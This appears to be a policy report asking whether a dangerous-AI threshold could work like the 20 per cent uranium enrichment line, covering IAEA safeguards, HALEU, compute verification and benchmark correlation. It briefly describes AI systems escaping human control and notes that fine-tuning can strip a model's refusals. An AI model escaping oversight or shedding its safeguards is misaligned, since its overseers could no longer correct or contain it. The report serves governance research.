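# Is dangerous AI a separate kind of system, or the next commercial model?

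## What is being compared, and who says what?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A small number of companies build them and sell access to programmers, drug researchers, law firms and the general public. People who fear the worst uses of AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, as do people who want their own country to develop the most advanced AI first. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), this analogy has prevailed over all others. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Advocates of international control look to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material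 stays in civilian use.

Those inspectors can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, so they need not take the owner's word for what the material is. Of uranium's two main isotopes, only uranium-235, the rare one, readily sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains a few per cent of it, and bomb material about 90 per cent. The formal line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent.

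In a data centre the same inspector would find racks of chips, and could at least count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists further checks, including cameras to show that nobody tampers with or removes the chips, searches for hidden rooms, and infrared satellite images to find undeclared sites. When a large model is being trained, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and communication with each other. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed on simulated data that a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm in the power draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements on a single chip to tell training from the work that an operator had declared. But both methods show only that training is under way. Neither would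 distinguish a company training a better coding assistant from a state training a system to break into power grids, and it is an open question whether measuring some other property would.

### How companies build and run a frontier model

A model could become dangerous at several points in its development, from raw data to finished product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 experts review evidence published before December 2025, describes this process in stages.

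Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data, and can remove some dangerous material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal nodes act on one another. For practical purposes the finished weights are the model, so anyone with a copy can run it and alter it. Most of a model's knowledge about viruses or software flaws comes from pretraining.

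Post-training then turns this raw predictor into a model that follows instructions and finishes tasks. Developers train it on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests, which is one safeguard along with filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access.

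Customers use a system built around the model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Extra software, called scaffolding, can give a model memory, a browser and a computer to operate. A model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with such tools and pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The operator can also use more computing power while the model runs, which lets it work through a problem at length before it answers. The experts found that during 2025, gains in ability came increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, and less from making models larger.

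Building on an existing model can be cheap, whereas developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars when the experts wrote. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen data, and can remove its refusals this way. Someone without the weights can train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation that has worked with as few as 1,000 examples.

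All this makes a model hard to assess. Uranium enriched to four per cent stays at four per cent until somebody feeds it into centrifuges, but what an unchanged file of weights can do depends on the tools, running time and permissions its operator allows. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from Huawei and Alibaba Cloud to the University of Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), and allows the boundary to move with tools, permissions and operating environments. This definition describes the technology sensibly, but an inspector could make little use of it.

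### What counts as strategically dangerous

In this report, "strategically dangerous AI" means AI that could help cause mass casualties, cripple infrastructure, escape human control or give one state a decisive advantage.

Help with biological or chemical weapons is the usual example of the first. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Cyberattacks have the longest record of actual misuse. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, it judged that current systems lacked the abilities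 for this.

Decisive advantage is harder to define. A state has it when its AI is so far ahead that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, but allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. They also call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

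A line that works for one of these dangers may be useless for another. With weapons and cyberattacks, as Gibbons points out, the harm comes when somebody uses a released model maliciously, so it depends on the user as well as the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that explains uranium enrichment but supplies no centrifuges. The explanation would leave a novice far from a bomb, but it may be all that a state with centrifuges still needs. Loss of control requires no malicious user, and a system that confers a decisive advantage may endanger everyone else precisely because it works as its owner wishes.

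The phrase "dual use", common in this debate, can add to the confusion because it has two meanings. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) distinguish them in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, the term covers research that brings large benefits but could also do large harm, whoever carries it out. The second meaning is the relevant one here. A language model that an army uses to plan deliveries of spare parts is a military AI system but poses little threat, while a commercial model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous even without military involvement. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want to keep the category from becoming too broad, so one criterion they consider is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Kitchen knives, for example, are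 used in at least half of knife crimes, but nobody regulates them as weapons technology.

Whether strategically dangerous AI is a separate kind of system or the next commercial model determines what states would give up by renouncing it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. These countries give up the dangerous process and still get the electricity. If dangerous AI is a separate kind of system, states could similarly renounce that system and keep coding assistants and drug discovery. If it is the next commercial model, they would have to give up the next product and everything its customers would have done with it. Few governments would do that on their own, and a company that tried would lose its customers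 to a competitor.

Legislators have started to write rules without settling whether dangerous AI is a separate kind of system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Somebody would then have to decide which models are dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI has nothing comparable. Under the proposal, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months. It has no level for decisive advantage, perhaps because it is a plan for American national security. Officials can draw levels on a smooth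 scale, as they do with speed limits, so the plan does not need a natural gap between safe and dangerous models. But the lack of a gap would make the plan more expensive, because a lot of lawful business might fall above the top level.

### The positions

Klyman and Piliero argue most directly against drawing a line between dangerous and commercial AI. They grant that nuclear weapons and AI share one helpful feature, which is that both depend on finite physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large model), but they see no other important similarities. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and they regard these two processes as having no peaceful purpose. That claim is too strong, since France extracts plutonium and reuses it in power reactors, but their argument requires only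 that a country can run reactors without either process. For AI they find "no narrow capability or 'mode'" that separates dangerous uses from peaceful ones in this way. The system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and the one that writes a firm's mass emails could write disinformation. They conclude that states should agree on rules of behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for encounters between their navies, and should not expect to keep the technology contained.

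Their two examples from 2024 show that the same skill serves both honest customers and criminals. Uranium-235 also has both uses, and reactor fuel differs from bomb material only in the concentration of the isotope. That difference provides a usable dividing line because power stations need only a concentration far below what a bomb needs. The absence of a special harmful "mode" therefore does not settle the question for AI, which depends on whether lawful customers would be content with models well below the level at which the danger begins. The two examples cannot show whether they would.

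Horowitz and Kahn start from a different property, excludability, or how far someone can restrict access to a resource. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only when its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Horowitz and Kahn think this control is weak and temporary. Smugglers have reportedly moved Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A trained model is also software, which anyone can copy indefinitely. Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of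 AI rises gradually with its performance.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the opposing view and treats training a model as the counterpart of enrichment. Chips, like uranium, are a key input that is hard to produce and that states could regulate. A 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside a nuclear power station is no easier to hide than the power station. The physical comparison seems right for the largest training runs, but it is less clear how long it will stay right, given how much ability developers now add after pretraining.

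The dispute over chips can also distract from the question of whether a line separates dangerous AI from other systems. Excludability concerns whether anyone could stop a state from crossing that line, not whether the line exists. If a cartel controlled every advanced chip in the world, it could decide who trains large models, but it would still have no way to tell which of its members' models were dangerous. Conversely, a clearly distinct class of dangerous systems might exist and spread on ordinary hardware.

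Much of the research that draws on nuclear history does not depend on a clear line between dangerous AI and other AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by problem: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Some study the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way of locking in American dominance. Other works adapt ideas about deterrence or look at how the law assigns liability for reactor accidents. Hatz finds that the analogy supplies concepts and warnings and makes it acceptable to discuss radical proposals, and that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Her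 review does not measure how many experts accept the comparison, because she included only works that set out to learn from it. But it shows that the analogy can be useful for many purposes even if AI has no equivalent of uranium enrichment. The lack of an equivalent would most weaken proposals to permit some AI systems and forbid others, because an inspector has to tell the two apart.

Hickey, whose work is included in Hatz's review, suggests that states might create a distinction between permitted and restricted AI systems where they cannot find one. The idea comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Hickey argues that better technical "distinguishability" between the two kinds of AI system would make later verification possible. Other proposals assume that a distinct class already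 exists or soon will, but they disagree about what belongs in it. It might consist of systems that combine wide-ranging ability with the capacity to act alone, AI that does the work of improving AI, or specialised tools, such as a model trained on genetic sequences, which a state could in principle restrict without restricting chatbots. Even specialised tools are not straightforward to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3, two models of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because users can adapt them to many different tasks.

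## How does the line between reactor fuel and bomb material work?

Uranium is easier to classify than a model of molecules because its classification depends mostly on one number, the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* puts typical power reactor fuel at 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, far below both the 20 per cent line and weapons-grade material.

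The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using the small difference in their mass. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed, which moves the heavier isotope toward the outside and leaves the gas nearer the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One pass achieves very little, so the operator sends the gas through a long chain of machines, and the share of uranium-235 rises slightly in each.

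A bomb needs a high share of uranium-235 because of how a chain reaction spreads. A uranium-235 nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and the reaction grows only if enough of them split other nuclei before they escape through the surface or uranium-238 absorbs them. The higher the share of uranium-238, the more neutrons are lost and the larger the lump of uranium has to be to compensate. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, the lump soon becomes too big to deliver as a weapon. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb in any quantity.

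### Why 20 per cent?

In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser trace the 20 per cent limit to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The physics alone gives no reason to choose that exact number. President Eisenhower had offered the world peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, and exporting small research reactors was expected to open a market for American power stations. A government directive required the exported fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but that phrase had no official definition.

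Hafstad held that no foreign country should receive enough uranium for even one weapon of one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima explosion. He relied on information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to treat uranium enriched to 10 per cent or less as safe in any quantity. Above that level he used a rule of thumb that halving the enrichment slightly more than triples the mass needed for a weapon. The rule gave about 2 kg for fully enriched uranium and 31 kg at 20 per cent, though he thought a weapon made from 20 per cent uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity".

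An enrichment limit of 10 per cent would have been safer, but research reactors perform better on richer fuel. Reactors using 20 per cent fuel needed only 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 than American reactors, which ran on weapons-grade fuel. Hafstad considered that a small sacrifice, so he recommended allowing exports of fuel enriched up to 20 per cent, with a second limit on the total mass that any one country could hold.

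The mass limit did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American vendors sold larger ones whose cores typically held 20 to 30 kg, so a single refuelling could take a country over the limit. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20 per cent rule as well and began to export weapons-grade fuel, almost 2.7 tonnes of it in 1967 alone. In 1978 it started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels that research reactors could use instead. The percentage limit came back into favour, but nobody revived the mass limit.

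The IAEA organises its inspections around the same 20 per cent threshold. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary classes uranium enriched to that level or above as "direct use" material and anything below it as "indirect use". The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. The quantities are 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, and 8 kg of plutonium. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months if it started with uranium below 20 per cent. It uses these estimates to help decide how often inspectors need to visit.

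Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, for example, uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Member states therefore have a financial reason to keep the current figure, even if the physics supports a lower one.

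### Most of the work comes before the line

Enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent for reactor fuel takes about three quarters of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent for a bomb, even though the percentage is only a twentieth as high.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, gives the formula. An enrichment plant splits a mass of feed, F, into a richer product, P, and a depleted remainder, W, which engineers call the tails. Write x for the share of uranium-235 in each. All the uranium that enters must come out again, and so must all the uranium-235:

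F = P + W

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

The separative work, S, is then

S = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F)), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The function V measures how well separated a material is. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches either pure isotope. In an ideal plant, S is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and therefore to the energy and equipment required.

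Using the two balance equations, making 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, with tails at 0.3 per cent, takes about 218 kg of feed and leaves about 217 kg of tails. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed term gives S ≈ 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

The same formula shows how much of this total the operator has used by each point in the process. The table assumes that the later stages send their leftovers back into the plant at the natural concentration.

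| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90% | Separative work spent | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 23.6 kg | 147 units | 76% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 units | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

The early stages take a lot of work because the plant must sort through hundreds of kilograms of material that is nearly all uranium-238. By 20 per cent enrichment, it has less than 5 kg left to handle. The line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is therefore a point on a continuum, close to the end of the work. A state that stockpiles uranium just below that line has only 8 per cent of the work left.

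This line has worked reasonably well for decades despite seeming poorly placed, mainly because most countries with reactors have no enrichment plant and buy fuel from the few that do. A buyer without centrifuges can't do the remaining quarter of the enrichment work needed to turn that fuel into bomb material.

### "Denatured" uranium in 1946

American scientists understood this dependence on plants before any power reactor existed. In March 1946 the State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy by a group led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their plan was the basis of the Baruch Plan.

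*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the nuclear industry into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. An international agency would own and run the dangerous ones, because the report placed little faith in inspectors who merely watched national programmes. Nations and companies could pursue the safe ones fairly freely. The report said a complete international monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might lose public support.

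An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of the main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or turning it into a weapon. By this test uranium mining was dangerous, even though it is many steps away from a bomb. An activity counted as safe if, with minimal supervision, it physically could not contribute to weapons, whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine were the clearest case, followed by small research reactors. Power reactors were more marginal, and the group called them safe only if they ran on "denatured" material.

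Denaturing uranium-235 or plutonium means mixing it with another isotope of the same element, which no ordinary chemical process can remove. The group believed the mixture would still work in a reactor but would not readily explode. Low-enriched uranium is denatured uranium in this sense. The group estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

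Even on these assumptions, safe reactors would have depended on dangerous plants to produce their denatured fuel. Those plants would have generated about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, so the international monopoly would have supplied about half of all nuclear electricity.

Public discussion soon exaggerated the value of denaturing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called together a group of its leading scientists, and the Department of State released their correction on 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after the plan appeared. The twelve signatories, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the plan, denied that "a system of control based solely on denaturing could provide adequate safety". They wrote that a country would probably need one to three years to recover enough material for a significant number of bombs if it had to build separation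 plants first, but only some months if the plants were ready. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

The value of the denatured material thus depended on knowing who owned separation plants, and the same is still true of low-enriched uranium. The original plan also allowed for error in the dividing line. It said that the line was not expected to be completely sharp, that "it will not stay fixed", and that no control agency deserved confidence unless it was competent to keep re-examining the line.

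### Iran's uranium at 60 per cent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections, but it does not limit how far they can enrich uranium. Iran owned its enrichment plants, so it could enrich uranium past 20 per cent and then to 60 per cent while inspectors measured the result.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. That much contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and 98 per cent of the separative work for a bomb is already done. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

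The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared another plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but has never let inspectors in. It has also kept them out of all the bombed sites. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but repeated that it was committed to resuming inspections when conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany have demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

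All sides in this dispute agree on what 60 per cent enrichment means. Inspectors could measure the uranium's enrichment if they had a sample, but they don't have one. Little work remains to bring uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade, so a modest plant would be enough.

### Fuel just below the line

Iran's stockpile is plainly on the dangerous side of the line. Experts disagree much more about high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a new reactor fuel on the other side. HALEU contains between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235. Most designers who use it favour 19.75 per cent, just under the 20 per cent limit, because richer fuel makes almost every design easier.

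Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in the journal *Science* that the practical limit for weapons is below 20 per cent, at about 12 per cent. They estimated that a bomb made from several hundred kilograms to a tonne of HALEU at 19.75 per cent could match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion. Regulators could once ignore this because only research reactors used the fuel, in small amounts. Many of the new power reactors would hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms each, so a single core might contain enough for a bomb. Kemp and colleagues proposed restricting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 per cent, or else guarding large quantities of anything richer as strictly as bomb material. This in effect revived Hafstad's forgotten point that between 10 and 20 per cent the quantity matters as well as the percentage.

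Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubt the estimate, which rests on a simple formula devised for much more highly enriched material. They also object that Kemp and colleagues spent only one sentence on the drawbacks of a lower limit. It would make some of the smallest reactors unviable and force fast reactors, which need a high concentration of fissile material to run, to switch to plutonium, which might make proliferation easier.

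Both sides cite J. Carson Mark, who until 1973 led the Los Alamos division that designed American weapons. Kemp and colleagues cite his 1984 testimony to Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10 per cent is usable in weapons. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark thought such a weapon possible "on paper", with penalties that were "quite tremendous". He also cautioned against black-and-white categories, since highly enriched uranium is itself a range of materials.

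The American Nuclear Society (2024), in an open letter to *Science*, pointed out that research reactors have run on HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. That record is reassuring about inspections, but it covers the small quantities that did not worry Kemp and colleagues. The society's other main objection was that the United States should not redefine an international threshold on its own.

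Some of the fuel is also awkward to steal. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels in Reactors* calculates that, for one type of reactor, a thief would need about 150,000 fuel pebbles, roughly a two-year supply, to collect the tonne that one weapon might take. This is a strong argument that the risk from terrorists is low, but a weaker one for a government that owns the reactor and can take the pebbles from its own store.

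Outsiders cannot resolve the technical question, because the relevant weapons research is secret. Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) cites public reports from American national laboratories that describe direct use of the fuel in a weapon as impractical but not impossible. Critics and defenders of the fuel both supported an official review. Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, replied in her statement on *Understanding and Assessing the Risks Associated with HALEU* (2025) that her agency was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies.

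Reactor companies are moving ahead without an answer. In July 2026 the US government made its third round of HALEU allocations, to support a NASA mission to Mars and a very small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that supply may fall short of demand in the near term. Once investors have paid for reactors that need fuel at 19.75 per cent, lowering the limit will cost far more than it would have in 2024.

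### Plutonium and submarines

Plutonium has no equivalent of the 20 per cent line. Uranium-fuelled reactors produce it as they run, and the mixture of isotopes in spent power-reactor fuel is worse for weapons than the plutonium that states make for the purpose. The planners of 1946 hoped denaturing would spoil material in this way, but the spoiling is not enough to prevent its use in a bomb. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997, in a passage that Kemp and colleagues quote, that a state or even a smaller group could use reactor-grade plutonium to build a bomb with a reliable yield of "one or a few kilotons". The IAEA therefore classes all plutonium as direct-use material unless it contains at least 80 per cent plutonium-238.

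Control of spent fuel relies instead on the difficulty of extracting its plutonium. The fuel is intensely radioactive, and extraction requires a reprocessing plant. Cosgrove and Read observe that governments generally tolerate the remaining risk because removing it would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled power.

Submarines complicate the line between reactor fuel and bomb material because they have a lawful use for highly enriched uranium. Richer fuel makes it easier to build a reactor that fits inside a hull, and according to Atomic Insights' *Does "highly" enriched uranium make it easier to build more compact reactors?*, Admiral Rickover designed the American submarine reactors around it. This matters less for the United States, which already has nuclear weapons, than for a country that has renounced them. Under the standard safeguards agreement, such a country may withdraw nuclear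 material from inspection while using it for a military activity that the agreement does not forbid. The IAEA gives naval propulsion as an example. The country must promise not to make explosives from the material and must agree the arrangements with the agency. While the fuel is at sea, other states have to rely largely on that promise.

### Four conditions for a usable line

The history of uranium suggests that states can base rules on a property even if the threshold they choose doesn't mark a natural break, as 20 per cent enrichment never did. But the property has to meet four practical conditions, and uranium meets some of them much better than others.

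Inspectors must be able to measure the property that defines the line. Enrichment is close to ideal because it is a physical ratio, so every laboratory should get the same answer, whatever the owner intends. A sample's enrichment level also stays the same until somebody processes it again. As Iran shows, this advantage disappears when a government denies inspectors access.

The line works only if lawful users rarely need to cross it. Ordinary power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, well below the 20 per cent line. After two decades of weapons-grade exports, engineers had to develop new fuels so that research reactors could also run below it. Navies still use uranium enriched above the line, and demand is growing for HALEU, which can be enriched to just below it. How well uranium meets this condition therefore depends on what customers want to build, and can change even if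 the physics of bombs does not.

For the line to work, crossing it must also require a step that others can see. Enrichment requires specialised plants, and suppliers coordinate their exports of the equipment. But going from 20 to 90 per cent is the smallest part of the work, so a state that already has centrifuges and a stockpile of enriched uranium can do it quickly and in a small building. In the 1990s, after the IAEA discovered undeclared activities in some states with full safeguards agreements, it began to look beyond declarations for signs of hidden material across a country's whole nuclear industry. The step is fairly easy to see in a country that buys its fuel, but hard to see in one that, like Iran, has its own stockpile and centrifuges.

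Finally, the line works only if anyone who stays below it is unable to make a bomb. That is true at 5 per cent enrichment. At 19.75 per cent it depends on a weapons calculation that the public cannot check, and Hafstad would have said that it depends on how many kilograms a country holds. A country can also bypass the line altogether by running its reactors on low-enriched uranium, without enriching any itself, and extracting plutonium for a bomb from the spent fuel. Inspectors guard against this by counting plutonium separately and watching for reprocessing plants, so the nuclear regime has never had to rely on the uranium line alone.

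## Do dangerous abilities rise together with the useful ones?

Nuclear power stations can run on fuel enriched far below bomb grade. A workable limit for AI would need a similar gap, allowing models that are capable enough for most customers but still well short of dangerous. That could be possible if a model can become much better at writing software or explaining chemistry without also becoming better at breaking into networks or guiding somebody through making a pathogen. If all these skills improve together, every improvement that customers pay for also brings the model closer to being dangerous.

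Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to compare models.

### One dimension behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.79 within a field, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across fields. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as a second coding test would.

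Principal component analysis measures how far a single dimension can account for this pattern. It starts from a table of each model's score on each benchmark and treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If abilities were unrelated, the points would form a round cloud and no direction would stand out. The first component would explain all the variance (the usual measure of spread) if abilities rose in lockstep, because the points would then lie along a line.

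In the simplest case there are k benchmarks with equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation r. The first component then explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 52.5 per cent. With no correlation it is 5 per cent.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to publicly available models that had only been pretrained. A few components captured most of the variation across common benchmarks. Within each family of models, each doubling of training compute raised these components by about the same amount.

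Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis with newer and harder benchmarks. The first component, the general capability factor, explained about half the variance. Every benchmark that contributed much to it did so positively and by a similar amount, whether it tested graduate-level science, programming or games. A second, much smaller component barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic.

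Half the variance is a lot for one factor to explain, and it is similar to the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists typically find in people. Some of the other half is noise, since the analysts had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, and some is probably real specialisation. The number of factors also depends on which tests the researchers choose. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one 2023 study found a single general factor, while another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

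### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from the single factor and gives each model one number. This solves the practical problem that benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on an old test, weak models get nothing right on a new one, and few models are tested on both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests through the models that they have in common. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

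score(m, b) = σ(α(b) · (C(m) − D(b))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23 per cent and GPT-5 about 88 per cent.

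Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, but they chose one for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average, although this is a lenient check because they had used the same scores to fit it. As a stricter check, they used the index to predict how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. They fitted this relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation.

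The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than their index scores predicted on a software repair test and worse on a test of recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Among the leading models, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the index, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI continuously updates a public version of the index, which uses a rescaled range and draws on 41 benchmarks.

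### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Few of these benchmarks test anything dangerous. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) came closer by measuring how strongly common safety benchmarks correlate with general capability across dozens of chat models. Many correlated highly, which shows that a safety benchmark may largely measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues worried that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety, so the study is only indirect evidence about hazardous skills.

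Computer security provides more direct evidence. Breaking into software takes two skills. The first is finding a flaw, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. The second is writing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to take control. Defenders need the first skill because they cannot repair a flaw they don't know about. The second seems useful only to attackers, so a regulator might hope to remove it from a model and keep the first.

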